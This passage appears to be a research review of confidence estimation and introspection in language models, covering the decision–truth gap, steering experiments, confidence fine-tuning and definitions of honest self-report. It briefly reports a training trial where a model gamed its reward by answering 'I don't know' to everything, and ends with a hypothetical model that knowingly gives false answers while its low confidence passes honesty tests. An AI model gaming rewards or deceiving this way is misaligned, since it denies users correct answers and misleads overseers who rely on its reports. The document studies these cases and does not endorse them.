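Kumaran tested whether stated confidence matches behavior in models that had no confidence training. A model first answers a question. A separate prompt then asks it to rate that answer, using either one of ten verbal labels or a number from 0 to 100. At this stage the prompts do not mention a later choice. Finally, the model sees the question and its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which replaces the answer with "I don't know". The standard prompt tells the model to be cautious and warns that some questions have no correct option.

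The rating can then predict two things, whether the model will abstain and whether its answer is right. Kumaran calls the difference the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means the rating predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. For comparison, Kumaran computed the same gap for the calibrated probability of the option the model chose. The table covers four models without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

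| Confidence signal | Median gap | Combinations with a gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, as a label | +0.13 | 7 of 8 |
| Verbalized, as a number | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| Token probability of the chosen option | +0.02 | 2 of 8 |

(The second row omits Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where the model stated 100 for more than 98% of its answers.) For four reasoning models, the gap for verbalized confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Over all 46 combinations, which also varied the prompt and the rating format, the average gap was +0.16. In the models without reasoning, verbalized confidence also predicted correctness less well than token probability did, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68 compared with 0.62 to 0.80.

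The size of the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Consider a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence c is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that an answer with confidence c is right with probability c. Suppose it abstains whenever c is below 0.5. Its confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1. Among its correct answers, confidence has the density 2c, and the share of its wrong answers with confidence below c is 2c − c². Therefore:

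AUROC for correctness = ∫₀¹ 2c (2c − c²) dc = 4/3 − 1/2 = 0.83

The gap is 0.17, about the same as Kumaran's average, even though this model's confidence is as truthful as possible. The gap arises because the model's decisions follow its confidence exactly, while whether its answers are correct also depends on chance: answers given at 70% confidence are still wrong three times in ten.

Kumaran acknowledges that a positive gap can arise in this way, and so used regression, for the models without reasoning, to remove from verbalized confidence everything that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, with an average AUROC of 0.66, but no longer predicted correctness (0.47). Kumaran concludes that verbalized confidence contains a component tied to commitment, separate from the evidence for the answer.

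The remainder would look much the same if verbalized confidence were an error-prone estimate of correctness on which the model also acts. Suppose a model overrates its knowledge of famous people. It will rate its answers about them highly and commit to them, whether or not they are right. The error in its estimate then predicts its decisions but not its accuracy. Kumaran assumes that errors in the rating would be measurement noise that predicts neither, but this holds only if the decision doesn't depend on the same errors. So the test shows that the rating and the decision share something besides accuracy, but it doesn't distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken belief about being right. Both fit the firmness hypothesis.

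The actual difficulty of the questions probably does not explain these results. Kumaran measured difficulty on SimpleQA as the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered each question correctly, with the options shuffled each time. Adding this score to the regression changed the share of predictive power that remained by less than two percentage points. Apparent difficulty is harder to rule out, because a question about a famous person can look easy and still be hard.

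Probes on Gemma 4's activations provide another control. A probe at the last token of the question predicted the later decision on whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.68, and a probe just after the answer reached 0.94, before the model had seen the prompt that offers abstention. Probing after the answer predicted correctness much less well, with an AUROC of 0.66. Kumaran interprets the rise from 0.68 to 0.94 as a sign that the decision signal emerges largely after the model has committed to an answer. But the options come after the question in the prompt, so the later probe could also use information from all four options. A judgement of how hard the complete item looks could account for part of the rise. A probe between the options and the answer would help to separate the two explanations.

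### When the prompt presents the answer as the model's own

Kumaran's prompts label the answer "Your previous answer", both when the model rates it and when it decides whether to commit to it. This label alone can affect confidence, since untuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) treat this as a choice-supportive bias in *Competing Biases Underlie Overconfidence and Underconfidence in LLMs*.

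Question difficulty alone can't explain why a model gives more confidence to an answer presented as its own than to the same answer under another model's name, because the question is the same in both cases. Few other results in this literature are as specific to the self. The effect is still no evidence of self-knowledge, since calling an answer the model's own doesn't make it more likely to be right. Suppose a model gives 80% to its own answers and 65% to the same answers under another model's name, and 60% of them are correct. The extra 15 points show that the model treats its own answers differently, but they make its confidence less accurate.

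The bias also complicates comparisons between the model's reported confidence and its decisions. An equal boost to every answer would leave the AUROCs unchanged, but a boost that varied by question could raise both the rating and the chance of committing on the same questions, and so contribute to the decision–truth gap.

### Changing the state and watching the decision

Correlations can't show that a model uses its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a more direct test, again in models without confidence training. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA twice, once with four options and once with a fifth option to abstain. In most of the study, "confidence" means the calibrated token probability of the option the model chose on the first pass.

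GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its token-probability confidence explained 10.6% of the variation in whether it abstained (measured by pseudo-R², a rough equivalent of explained variance for yes/no outcomes). The difficulty score from 20 runs of GPT-4o explained 1.9%, and a summary of the question's meaning taken from sentence embeddings explained 1.7%. Adding difficulty to a statistical model that already included confidence explained almost no further variation.

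So a simple difficulty rule does not explain GPT-4o's decisions. But the question-only predictor was weak, because it compressed each embedding to ten numbers and was not given the options. A large model given both the question and the options might have predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better.

The intervention used Gemma 3 27B. For questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers measured how far the probability of its best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining. They selected 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small gap from the two extremes. They subtracted the average activations for the small-gap questions from those for the large-gap questions to get a high-confidence vector, and reversed its sign to get a low-confidence vector. They then added one of these vectors to the activations at a single layer while the model processed 500 other questions.

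| Steering | Abstentions | Accuracy on the questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

These figures are averages over layers 30 to 40. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The vector clearly controls whether the model answers, mostly by moving its threshold for answering. It had much less effect on how well the model chose which questions to answer. Assuming the model kept the answers it gave under the low-confidence push, it was about 51% accurate on the additional questions it answered under the high-confidence push, only eight points below its accuracy on the answers it kept.

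The result is limited as evidence about confidence because the researchers built the vector by ranking questions by the lead over the abstention option, so it probably contains some plain inclination to choose that option. They also report that about 67% of the effect ran through a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers. But Gemma chose whichever option had the highest probability, so taking probability away from abstention is nearly the same as not abstaining. The 67% figure is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism.

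A difficulty signal could also produce the steering result. Questions with a large lead were probably easier on average, and the researchers balanced the two groups by the position of the chosen option, not by difficulty, so the vector may represent "this looks easy". They repeated the analysis that gave 67% with difficulty as a control and got 71%, but that controls for the difficulty of the test questions, not for what the vector represents.

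The study also varied the rule for abstaining. GPT-4o received an instruction to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T running from 0 to 100. A model that used its confidence as a probability would be equally likely to answer or abstain when T equalled its confidence. The fitted rule for GPT-4o, leaving out a small correction for difficulty, was:

T at the point of indifference = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

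GPT-4o's threshold was about 46% for an answer with 80% confidence, so it often abstained when the instruction told it to answer. The weight on confidence relative to the instructed threshold was 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B, 1.05 for a DeepSeek model and 1.49 for a smaller Qwen model. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt. Confidence guided the decisions of all four models, but only DeepSeek weighted it about as heavily as the threshold.

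The study also used verbalized confidence to predict abstention. It correlated with the token-probability measure at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other, even though verbalized confidence was the worse predictor of correctness. Activations at the last token before Gemma's answer contained information about both measures, but they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. The study concludes that internal confidence signals, rather than privileged access to whether the answer is correct, drive the decision to abstain.

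Kumaran's later experiment steered Gemma 4 with a direction taken from its verbalized confidence. The direction was the difference in activations between answers with high and low confidence ratings, minus the part shared with token probability. Adding the low-confidence version while the model was choosing made it abstain more often. Adding the high-confidence version reduced abstention only a little, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with.

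This is closer to the ideal test, because a direction defined by the model's ratings of its answers changes its decisions about them. But Kumaran steered only the decision, so the experiment doesn't show that one intervention changes both the report and the decision. Question difficulty could also explain this result if the model rates answers to easy-looking questions more highly. To rule this out, one could build the vector from pairs of questions that are equally hard for other models but whose answers Gemma rates differently.

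### From delegating to reporting

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on one kind of judgement about its knowledge and test whether it improves at another kind it wasn't trained on. If both judgements depend on the same internal state, better access to that state should improve both.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper hypothesizes that models already have a weak capacity to evaluate their own uncertainty, and that later training connects it to their reports and decisions. In one task, the model states its confidence, which the researchers compare with how uncertain it is between the answer options when it answers the question directly in a separate pass. In the other task, a delegation game, the model decides whether to answer or defer.

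The pretrained model's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty better than chance, and the match improved with instruction tuning (general training to follow requests) and again with LoRA fine-tuning. Training on the delegation game alone also improved the stated confidence, although the labels were only "answer" or "delegate", not confidence numbers. After training, the activations that produce the model's report contained more information about its uncertainty when answering directly. Intervening on the relevant directions changed the confidence reports but left answer accuracy largely intact.

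The transfer is evidence that delegating and reporting share a signal, because a model that had only learned to write better-looking percentages would not have improved after training without percentages. The interventions also indicate that the report depends on directions in the activations that the model doesn't need in order to answer.

However, this work uses uncertainty over the answer options as its measure, which shows how firmly the model holds an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Both the transfer and the early signal could also occur if the model were tracking only difficulty. Models tend to be uncertain on hard questions, so a model that learned to delegate questions that look hard could also learn to report low confidence on them. The directions could likewise represent perceived difficulty. As in the experiments where one model predicts another's correctness, the missing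 comparison is a second model trained on the same labels.

### Rating one question and choosing between two

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* reports that training does not transfer between two other kinds of judgement. In the rating task, a model answers one question and states its confidence as a number. In the comparison task, the model sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. A model that forms an estimate for each question could do the comparison by picking the question with the higher estimate.

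The researchers based the labels on how consistently the model answered each question. For the rating task, the label was the usual accuracy of answers with that level of consistency. For the comparison task, it was the question with the more consistent answers. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1-70B on trivia, school mathematics and academic questions, then tested them on three sets of unfamiliar questions about common misconceptions, medicine and law.

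The table gives the average change in AUROC for GPT-4.1 mini on these three sets. In the rating column, AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers. In the comparison column, AUROC is the chance that the model picks the question where its samples agree more.

| Training | Rating one question | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Comparison only | −0.02 | +0.07 |
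| Both | +0.08 | +0.13 |

Each kind of training improved performance on its own task but not on the other. Rating training also did not improve the comparisons when the researchers scored them by correctness instead of consistency. In GPT-4.1 mini, joint training on both tasks did better than either kind alone. In Llama-3.1-70B, it improved the ratings, but the comparisons were slightly worse than after comparison training alone (0.66 against 0.69).

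The researchers interpret the failure to transfer as a sign that the models use separate routines for the two judgements rather than drawing both from one uncertainty signal. A simpler possibility is that the training mainly taught the models to express a signal in a particular format. Before training, GPT-4.1 mini's confidence clustered at values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and learning to use the rest of the scale does not help a model choose between two questions. But this would not explain why training on comparisons failed to improve the ranking of single answers, unless the clustering hid the improvement.

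A difficulty-only account explains this result no better than an account based on self-knowledge. If training had sharpened a general sense of which questions are hard, the model should have been able to use it for both tasks. So the result counts against any single estimate shared by all of a model's confidence judgements, whatever the estimate describes. It also suggests caution about the successful transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, where both judgements concern one question at a time and the tasks may be similar enough for a narrow skill to carry over.

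The labels limit how much the trained ratings could reflect whether answers were true. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini directly on the consistency scores, without converting them into accuracies. AUROC was essentially unchanged, but ECE was 0.27 higher, so the accuracy information corrected the scale of the ratings, while the ability to rank answers came from consistency.

### Training on "Do you know the answer?"

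Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models on whether their reports of knowing an answer matched the answers they gave. They asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, "Do you know the answer to the following question?" The model replied yes or no. Because the conversations are separate, the model can't judge its answer by rereading it.

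The method creates many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights and scores each copy on pairs of such conversations. A copy earns 2 points for a correct answer and a "yes", nothing for a wrong answer and a "yes", and 1 point for a "no" whether its answer was correct or wrong. The method then moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

The scoring rule has to reward correct answers as well as reports that match the model's behaviour. In an early trial that rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question and to report that it did not know, which made its reports perfectly accurate. Training can therefore produce a match by changing the model's behaviour to fit its reports.

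Park and colleagues also derived a continuous confidence from the same prompt:

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

This confidence is a token probability, although the training used only the words. The table gives its AUROC for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and compares the new method with the calibration training of Kapoor and colleagues.

| Model | Before training | Calibration training | Yes/no training |
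|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.601 | 0.640 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.676 | 0.709 | 0.747 |

The yes/no training reached about 0.75 at every size, and confidence in correct and wrong answers moved towards opposite ends of the scale. Calibration training had the larger effect on ECE, which fell from 73.3% to 2.1% in the 3B model, while AUROC rose by only 0.04. The yes/no training also changed the 3B model's answers, raising its accuracy on the trivia questions from 35.7% to 51.2%, so the before-and-after figures do not always describe the same answers.

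Park and colleagues' main measure, d′, compares how often the model says "yes" to questions that it answers correctly (the hit rate) and to questions that it gets wrong (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that says "yes" to everything gains nothing, which is why Park and colleagues prefer this measure to simple agreement. They describe their framework as controlling for the shortcuts that can imitate self-knowledge. The measure itself does not control for difficulty. The rule from the calibration example, which never looks at the model, could say "yes" to all 500 easy questions and "no" to all 500 hard ones. Its hit rate would be 450/600 = 0.75 and its false-alarm rate 50/400 = 0.125:

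d′ = 0.67 + 1.15 = 1.82

The best trained model scored 1.02 on the trivia questions. The example separates easy and hard questions unusually sharply, so the comparison doesn't show which is the better predictor. But it does show that a rule based only on difficulty can produce a high d′.

The trained models' d′ also improved on three other sets of factual questions and in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. Park and colleagues present these results as evidence that the models did not learn shortcuts that work only on the training questions or only in English. But a model relying on a general sense of which facts are obscure would pass both tests, because translating a question doesn't make the fact less obscure.

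The test of behaviour uses a prompt that the models never saw in training, which asks the question directly and tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. After training, the 3B model answered correctly, or abstained where it would have been wrong, in 78.1% of cases, up from 59.9%. This share rose by 12 points in the 1.5B model and 7 points in the 7B model, but fell slightly, from 84.8% to 83.1%, in Qwen2.5 14B. Training on reports thus carried over to decisions in most of these models, which would be expected if reports and decisions draw on a shared state, but also if they draw on a shared sense of difficulty.

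Transfer in the other direction, from learning when to refuse to reporting knowledge, was much worse with R-Tuning, an existing method that trains a model to refuse questions outside its knowledge. Park and colleagues applied it to the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B. It greatly improved the measure of abstention that R-Tuning targets, but d′ for the "do you know" question fell from 0.44 to −0.24. The model had become more likely to say "yes" to questions it got wrong than to those it got right.

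A test on invented facts gives the result that is hardest to explain by difficulty alone. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the questions and answers in FictionalQA, a dataset about events that never happened. Its accuracy on the dataset rose from 1.5% to 51.6%, about what one would expect if it had learned the half it saw. They then ran the yes/no training on ordinary trivia only, so the model never practised saying whether it knew a fictional fact. On the fictional questions, d′ still rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

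An outside reader could not work out from general knowledge which invented facts this network had learned, because nobody in the stories is famous and the original model's 1.5% shows that the answers are almost impossible to guess. The improvement therefore probably draws on information private to the model, and it was larger than a general increase in "yes" answers could explain. Two weaker explanations remain. Some invented facts may be easier to memorize than others, for instance because the answer is a common word, and a judge of difficulty could notice that. The model may also recognize the wording of a question from training, which is private information but is not the same as detecting that the answer is available.

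A stronger version would train two copies of the model, each on a different half of the fictional facts, then give both the same yes/no training on trivia and ask both all the questions. If each copy said "yes" mainly to questions about its own half, neither the difficulty of the questions nor the ease of memorizing the facts could explain the difference.

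## When fine-tuned confidence counts as honest self-report

Even if each copy recognized only its own half of the invented facts, people could still disagree about whether its confidence was an honest self-report, because "honest" can mean several things. An honest report might have to be accurate on average, match the answers the model would give on further tries, depend causally on the model's own state, or carry information that an outsider lacks. Each requirement needs its own test.

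| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Accurate on average | Grade many answers and compare the confidence with the share that are correct |
| Matches repeated answers | Sample the model again and count the contradictions |
| Depends on the model's own state | Change that state and check whether the number changes with it |
| Carries information that outsiders lack | Train an outside predictor on the same grades and compare |

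In the causal requirement, "state" has to mean the state that the number describes, because any number a network writes depends on some of its activations.

### Meeting one requirement and missing the rest

A constant score, like the 0.6 for every question in the calibration example, can be accurate only on average. It stays the same whether the model would repeat its answer on every try or change it. Nothing in the model's state affects the score, and anyone who knows the model's overall accuracy could supply it.

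A model's stated confidence can match how consistently it answers because the model has memorized the number. Suppose researchers sample a model's answers to 1,000 questions, label each question with the share of samples that agree, and fine-tune the model until it reproduces the labels exactly. It then states 95% wherever 95% of its samples agree. If many of those answers are false, 95% overstates how often the model is right. Anyone with the list of labels could also state the same numbers, and if later training made the model waver on one of these questions, it would still state 95%. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, named this pattern causal bypassing, in which training produces an accurate report of a state without making the report depend on that state.

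A model's stated confidence can depend on its internal state and still misdescribe it. For example, confidence might rise with how firmly the model holds an answer, but only from 95% to 99%. Making the model less sure would lower the number, so the state does affect it. But if half the model's sampled answers contradict the one it gave, 95% overstates how firmly it holds that answer, and is probably far above its accuracy too. If the model is firm about famous people and unsure about obscure ones, an outsider can also predict the number from a person's fame.

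A model's confidence can carry information that no outsider has and still fail every other test. Suppose a model has trained on half of a set of invented facts, as in the experiment by Park and colleagues. Suppose also that it gives 60% confidence on questions whose wording it recognizes and 50% on all others, but gets 95% of the recognized questions right and 2% of the others. Outsiders don't know which facts it trained on, so its confidence separates right from wrong answers better than any outside prediction. But both confidence values are far from the actual accuracy, and 60% is much too low for answers that the model would repeat almost every time. The confidence also depends on whether the wording is familiar, not on whether the model can retrieve the answer, so it would stay at 60% if further training erased the answers but left the wording familiar.

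### A causal link as the standard

Researchers who study introspection in language models disagree mainly about the causal requirement and the requirement about outsiders. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) defend the looser standard, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report.

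Comșa and Shanahan illustrate this with two examples from Google's Gemini models. In one, the model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't do that, and they reject the description as an imitation of the human accounts of writing in its training data.

In the other example, the model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. (Temperature controls how randomly the system picks each token.) At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and judged the temperature low because the sentence was simple and factual. At a high setting, it wrote a strange sentence about stampeding hordes and judged the temperature high. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting shaped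 the text and the model reached its report by reasoning about that text. Humans have no sampling temperature, so the model can't have been copying human self-descriptions.

On this view, the model needs no special access to itself. Comșa and Shanahan point to theories that people, too, learn about their own minds with the methods they use on other people. They add that a model could estimate and report its uncertainty by sampling several answers to a question and measuring how similar they are. This would count as introspection under their definition, although anyone else could sample the model's answers in the same way.

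Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object to this definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the person then correctly says they have a fever, the report satisfies the definition because it is accurate and their body temperature caused it, even though they learned about the fever from the thermometer, as a nurse would.

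Comșa and Shanahan discuss the possible reply that a model could do the intermediate reasoning in a hidden monologue. Song and colleagues answer that hiding the text makes no difference, because an outsider could still prompt the model and judge the temperature from what it writes. A better reply, in the post *Introspection in LLMs*, is that a single pass through the network allows very little thinking, so a ban on intermediate text would exclude much that deserves to be called introspection. The thermometer story is a weaker objection to the honesty of a self-report than it looks, because someone who reads a thermometer and reports a fever is telling the truth on good grounds, even without a special way of knowing it.

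The causal standard may be harder for fine-tuned confidence to meet than these examples suggest. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Confidence training could similarly teach a model to state accurate confidence without consulting its own knowledge. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning taught models to report signals inside the network, but the reports did not causally depend on those signals. Changing the signals during training corrected this. Most confidence training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on grades, without such interventions.

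It is also unclear which causal links should count. If a model has learned an error rate for each topic, those rates are stored in its weights and cause its confidence, so the cause is internal. But does a 30% that comes from those rates describe an internal state? The post *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* raises the more general problem that the definition is plausible only once someone specifies the causal process it requires.

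### Privileged access as the standard

Song and colleagues define introspection more strictly, as a process that gives a system information about its own internal states more reliably than a third party without special knowledge of the situation could get it using the same amount of computation or less.

They tested the temperature example on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). Running each prompt three times at 21 temperature settings from 0 to 2 gave 567 responses per model. The models almost always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Their reports reflected the style of the sentence, which the prompt had largely determined.

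A further experiment used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. In one condition, the model that wrote a sentence judged its own temperature in the same response. In the other, a model judged the temperature afterwards from the prompt and the sentence. The writer did no better than a different model, and accuracy was no better than guessing in either condition.

A tie at the level of guessing is weak evidence about privileged access, because a single short sentence may not contain enough information for anyone to succeed. Temperature also differs from confidence because the system applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the setting can affect the network only through the resulting text, whereas the network itself computes how firmly a model holds an answer. An earlier study by some of the same researchers tested something closer to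 confidence. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it found that models' stated judgements of whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. The survey describes the overall evidence on privileged access as mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists results on both sides.

Whether fine-tuned confidence meets the definition depends heavily on how much compute an outsider may use. A model that states a number after its answer needs only a few extra tokens. An outsider who samples the model 20 times can measure its firmness well, but uses many times the compute, so this outsider doesn't disqualify the model's report. A similar model that reads the question once uses comparably little compute, and in the experiments on predicting correctness it did about as well as the model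 itself. It is less certain that this second outsider disqualifies the report, because the definition requires an outsider "without special knowledge", and those outside predictors had first trained on thousands of the target model's graded answers.

The strongest argument against making privileged access a condition of honesty is that a report's honesty would then depend on what other people can do. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, explain privileged access with the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while others have to infer it from your face or from what you say. If someone invented a cheap blood test that detected hunger just as reliably, your reports of hunger would be no less honest, but under Song and colleagues' definition you would no longer be introspecting.

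They would probably answer that the definition is about usefulness. They want to know when we can learn something by asking a model about itself that we couldn't learn from an external evaluator, and we learn nothing extra from a report that fails the comparison. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whom to ask, but it is less convincing as a standard of honesty, because a person can honestly tell you something you already know.

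Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review reads the answer off its hidden states, but nobody concludes that it is examining those states. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own first-level processing, for example as "my answer was a guess". They admit they have no direct test for this. A model can also predict its own response without such a representation, by starting to compute the response and reading off the result. For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, a direct readout of how firmly the model holds it would be just as useful as the model's representation of that firmness.

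### Forecasting from a track record

Xiao and colleagues doubt that confidence needs introspection at all. They compare it to the work of human forecasters, who improve by recording their predictions, checking them against events, and correcting for regular mistakes. A language model normally has no such record of itself. What a confidence score estimates, in their notation slightly simplified, is

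P(correct | question, response)

and they see no obvious reason why the network that wrote the response should be better at estimating this than any other network. They conclude that confidence estimation is a skill learned from records of past correctness, and that it transfers between models.

Besides the trained predictors, they tested an untrained judge that had a record of the target's past answers in its prompt. For each new answer, they retrieved the five most similar graded examples from that record and asked the judge to reason and then verbalize its confidence as a percentage. With the record, Qwen3-32B's accuracy in judging Gemma3-27B's answers rose from 80.7% to 83.3%, and its ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.119. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve, so a judge may need some minimum ability to use a record. The examples might have helped partly by supplying facts relevant to the new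 question, as well as by showing where Gemma tends to fail.

The formula's weak point is that it includes only public information. If the model's internal state **h** also contains information about whether the answer is right, then the best possible estimate is P(correct | question, response, **h**), which only the model itself, or someone with access to its activations, can compute. How much **h** adds is an empirical question. On ordinary questions it seems to add very little, and Xiao and colleagues' results support this. But forecasting from a model's record works only where the record contains a pattern. The choice of which invented facts to train on followed no pattern in the questions, so a record of which ones a model got right would not help anyone predict its success on the next one, and only **h** could.

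A forecast based on past accuracy can still be honest. A radiologist who knows from her past work that she misreads one in ten scans of this type is being truthful when she tells a patient so. A model that gives 30% confidence because it usually gets such questions wrong is honest in the same way. But a user may wrongly take the number to mean that the model searched its memory for this fact and found little.

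### Faithfulness where truth is out of reach

In a 2026 position paper, Yona and colleagues argue that models should aim to express their actual uncertainty, because they may never be able to separate all their true answers from their false ones. Most of the published AUROCs they collect for confidence signals on factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85, and they use a simulation to show what is lost when the separation is this imperfect.

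Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right and 25 wrong. Its developers want to reduce the errors to 5 by withholding the least confident answers. In the simulation, where the AUROC is 0.71, this means also withholding 52% of the correct answers, or 39 of the 75. An AUROC of 0.85 would still mean losing about 28% of them, and the loss drops below 5% only at 0.95 or more. (The figures seem to count errors as a share of all questions, since a simple bell-curve calculation on that basis gives almost the same losses. If so, the cautious model is left with 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and about one in eight of the answers it does give is still wrong.)

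Their alternative is to give the uncertain answers and hedge them. If a model has well-calibrated 60% confidence in a group of answers, withholding the group also withholds the 60% that are right. With a suitable hedge, the user gets the correct answers, and the wrong ones do less harm. They consider this feasible in principle because the model's confidence is internal to the system. A model that gives an answer a probability of 0.6 only has to detect that number and choose words that express it, whether or not the number corresponds to anything in the world.

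Yona and colleagues discuss the objection that models may represent the truth internally even when their answers are wrong, so researchers should keep looking for better probes. This objection concerns honesty as well as accuracy. If all of a model's samples named Sydney as the capital of Australia while its internal state contained evidence against that answer, stating high confidence would match the samples but leave out the evidence. Yona and colleagues reply that a general representation of truth is unlikely to cover all obscure facts, and that signals of confidence are already available. Results from Cheang and colleagues give this reply some support, because their probes separated false associations from correct answers only weakly. But the probes did better than chance, so a perfectly faithful model might still leave out some evidence against its own answers.

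Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal is about questions of fact, not creative writing, and that a long response can flag one doubtful date or line of code without hedging the rest.

### Choosing a predictor and keeping it current

An outside predictor can be the better choice for someone who just needs to know which answers to trust. Xiao and colleagues compared Llama3-70B's own P(True), without confidence training, with their much smaller generalized predictor. In judging Llama's answers, Llama had an AUROC of 0.584 and the predictor 0.849. They also simulated a system that withholds doubtful answers to keep its error rate at 5%. The system could answer 30.0% more questions with the outside predictor than with Llama's own confidence, and 10.8% more than with a predictor trained on a single model's record. Each judgement took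 about an eighth of a second. The comparison with Llama favors the predictor, which was trained for the task, but it is still the relevant comparison for a company choosing between the two.

Any predictor that relies on difficulty can go out of date when the target model changes. The spreadsheet of Alice's mistakes would be a poor guide after she had spent a year in Lisbon. The thousand questions from the calibration example show how badly this can go. Suppose an update raises the model's accuracy on the hard questions from 30% to 90%, while the difficulty rule still gives them 0.3 and the easy ones 0.9:

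ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.3 − 0.9| = 0.3

The AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.5 because the two groups are now equally likely to be right. Refitting the scores on a small sample of new grades would raise those at 0.3 to 0.9 and bring the ECE back to 0, but the AUROC would stay at 0.5 because nothing in the record would separate right answers from wrong ones.

Training the model to state its own confidence does not remove the problem. Yona and colleagues point out that fixed training labels describe what the model knew when researchers made them, so a label can teach the model to express doubt about a fact it has since learned. Kapoor and colleagues see a similar difficulty in training one network to give both answers and confidence, since the correctness labels would change during training. Stated confidence that depends on the model's current state should adjust by itself, but perhaps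 not immediately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned new behaviour long before they could report it faithfully.

Park and colleagues taught their model invented facts before the yes/no training. Teaching it new facts afterwards, without confidence labels, would show whether its stated confidence changes as its knowledge changes.

### What people do with the scores

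Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether confidence scores affect people's decisions. They recruited 181 participants in the United States, about 20 for each version of the study. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In most versions, they saw an answer from Mistral 7B Instruct, which they could follow or ignore, and a percentage for its confidence. The percentage came from the untrained model's P(True), a fine-tuned predictor, or a random number generator.

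In a study that Kapoor and colleagues describe as preliminary, participants who saw confidence scores from a fine-tuned predictor agreed with the model more often when the scores were high. The untrained model's scores clustered together, so they gave participants little guidance. Participants mostly ignored random scores. Average accuracy hardly differed between the types of score. Access to confidence scores helped the weakest participants most.

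Several participants described their own thresholds. One became very skeptical below 50%, another personally checked the answer when the score was under 45%, and a third felt comfortable with anything above 40%. With thresholds like these, it matters whether answers scored at 45% are correct about 45% of the time.

Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could quickly discover that random scores were useless. Outside a study, people often don't find out, and they might then follow meaningless scores as readily as good ones. Kapoor and colleagues make the related point that confidence scores could have a larger effect where users get no feedback. Participants also couldn't see where a score came from, so a predictor that used only the question would have affected them in the same way as a model reading its own state, if both had produced the same numbers.

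### Calibration and disclosure

A model can meet all four requirements without being candid in general. Suppose it knows the answers to a set of questions but deliberately gives false ones, each with a confidence of 5%. Its confidence is almost perfectly calibrated. If it invents a different falsehood on each try, the low confidence also matches the inconsistency of its repeated answers. The confidence is low because the model chose to answer falsely, so it depends on the model's own state, and an outsider who doesn't know about this choice could not predict it. Yet the model has disclosed nothing of what it knows, because the requirements apply to the confidence attached to an answer and not to the choice of answer.

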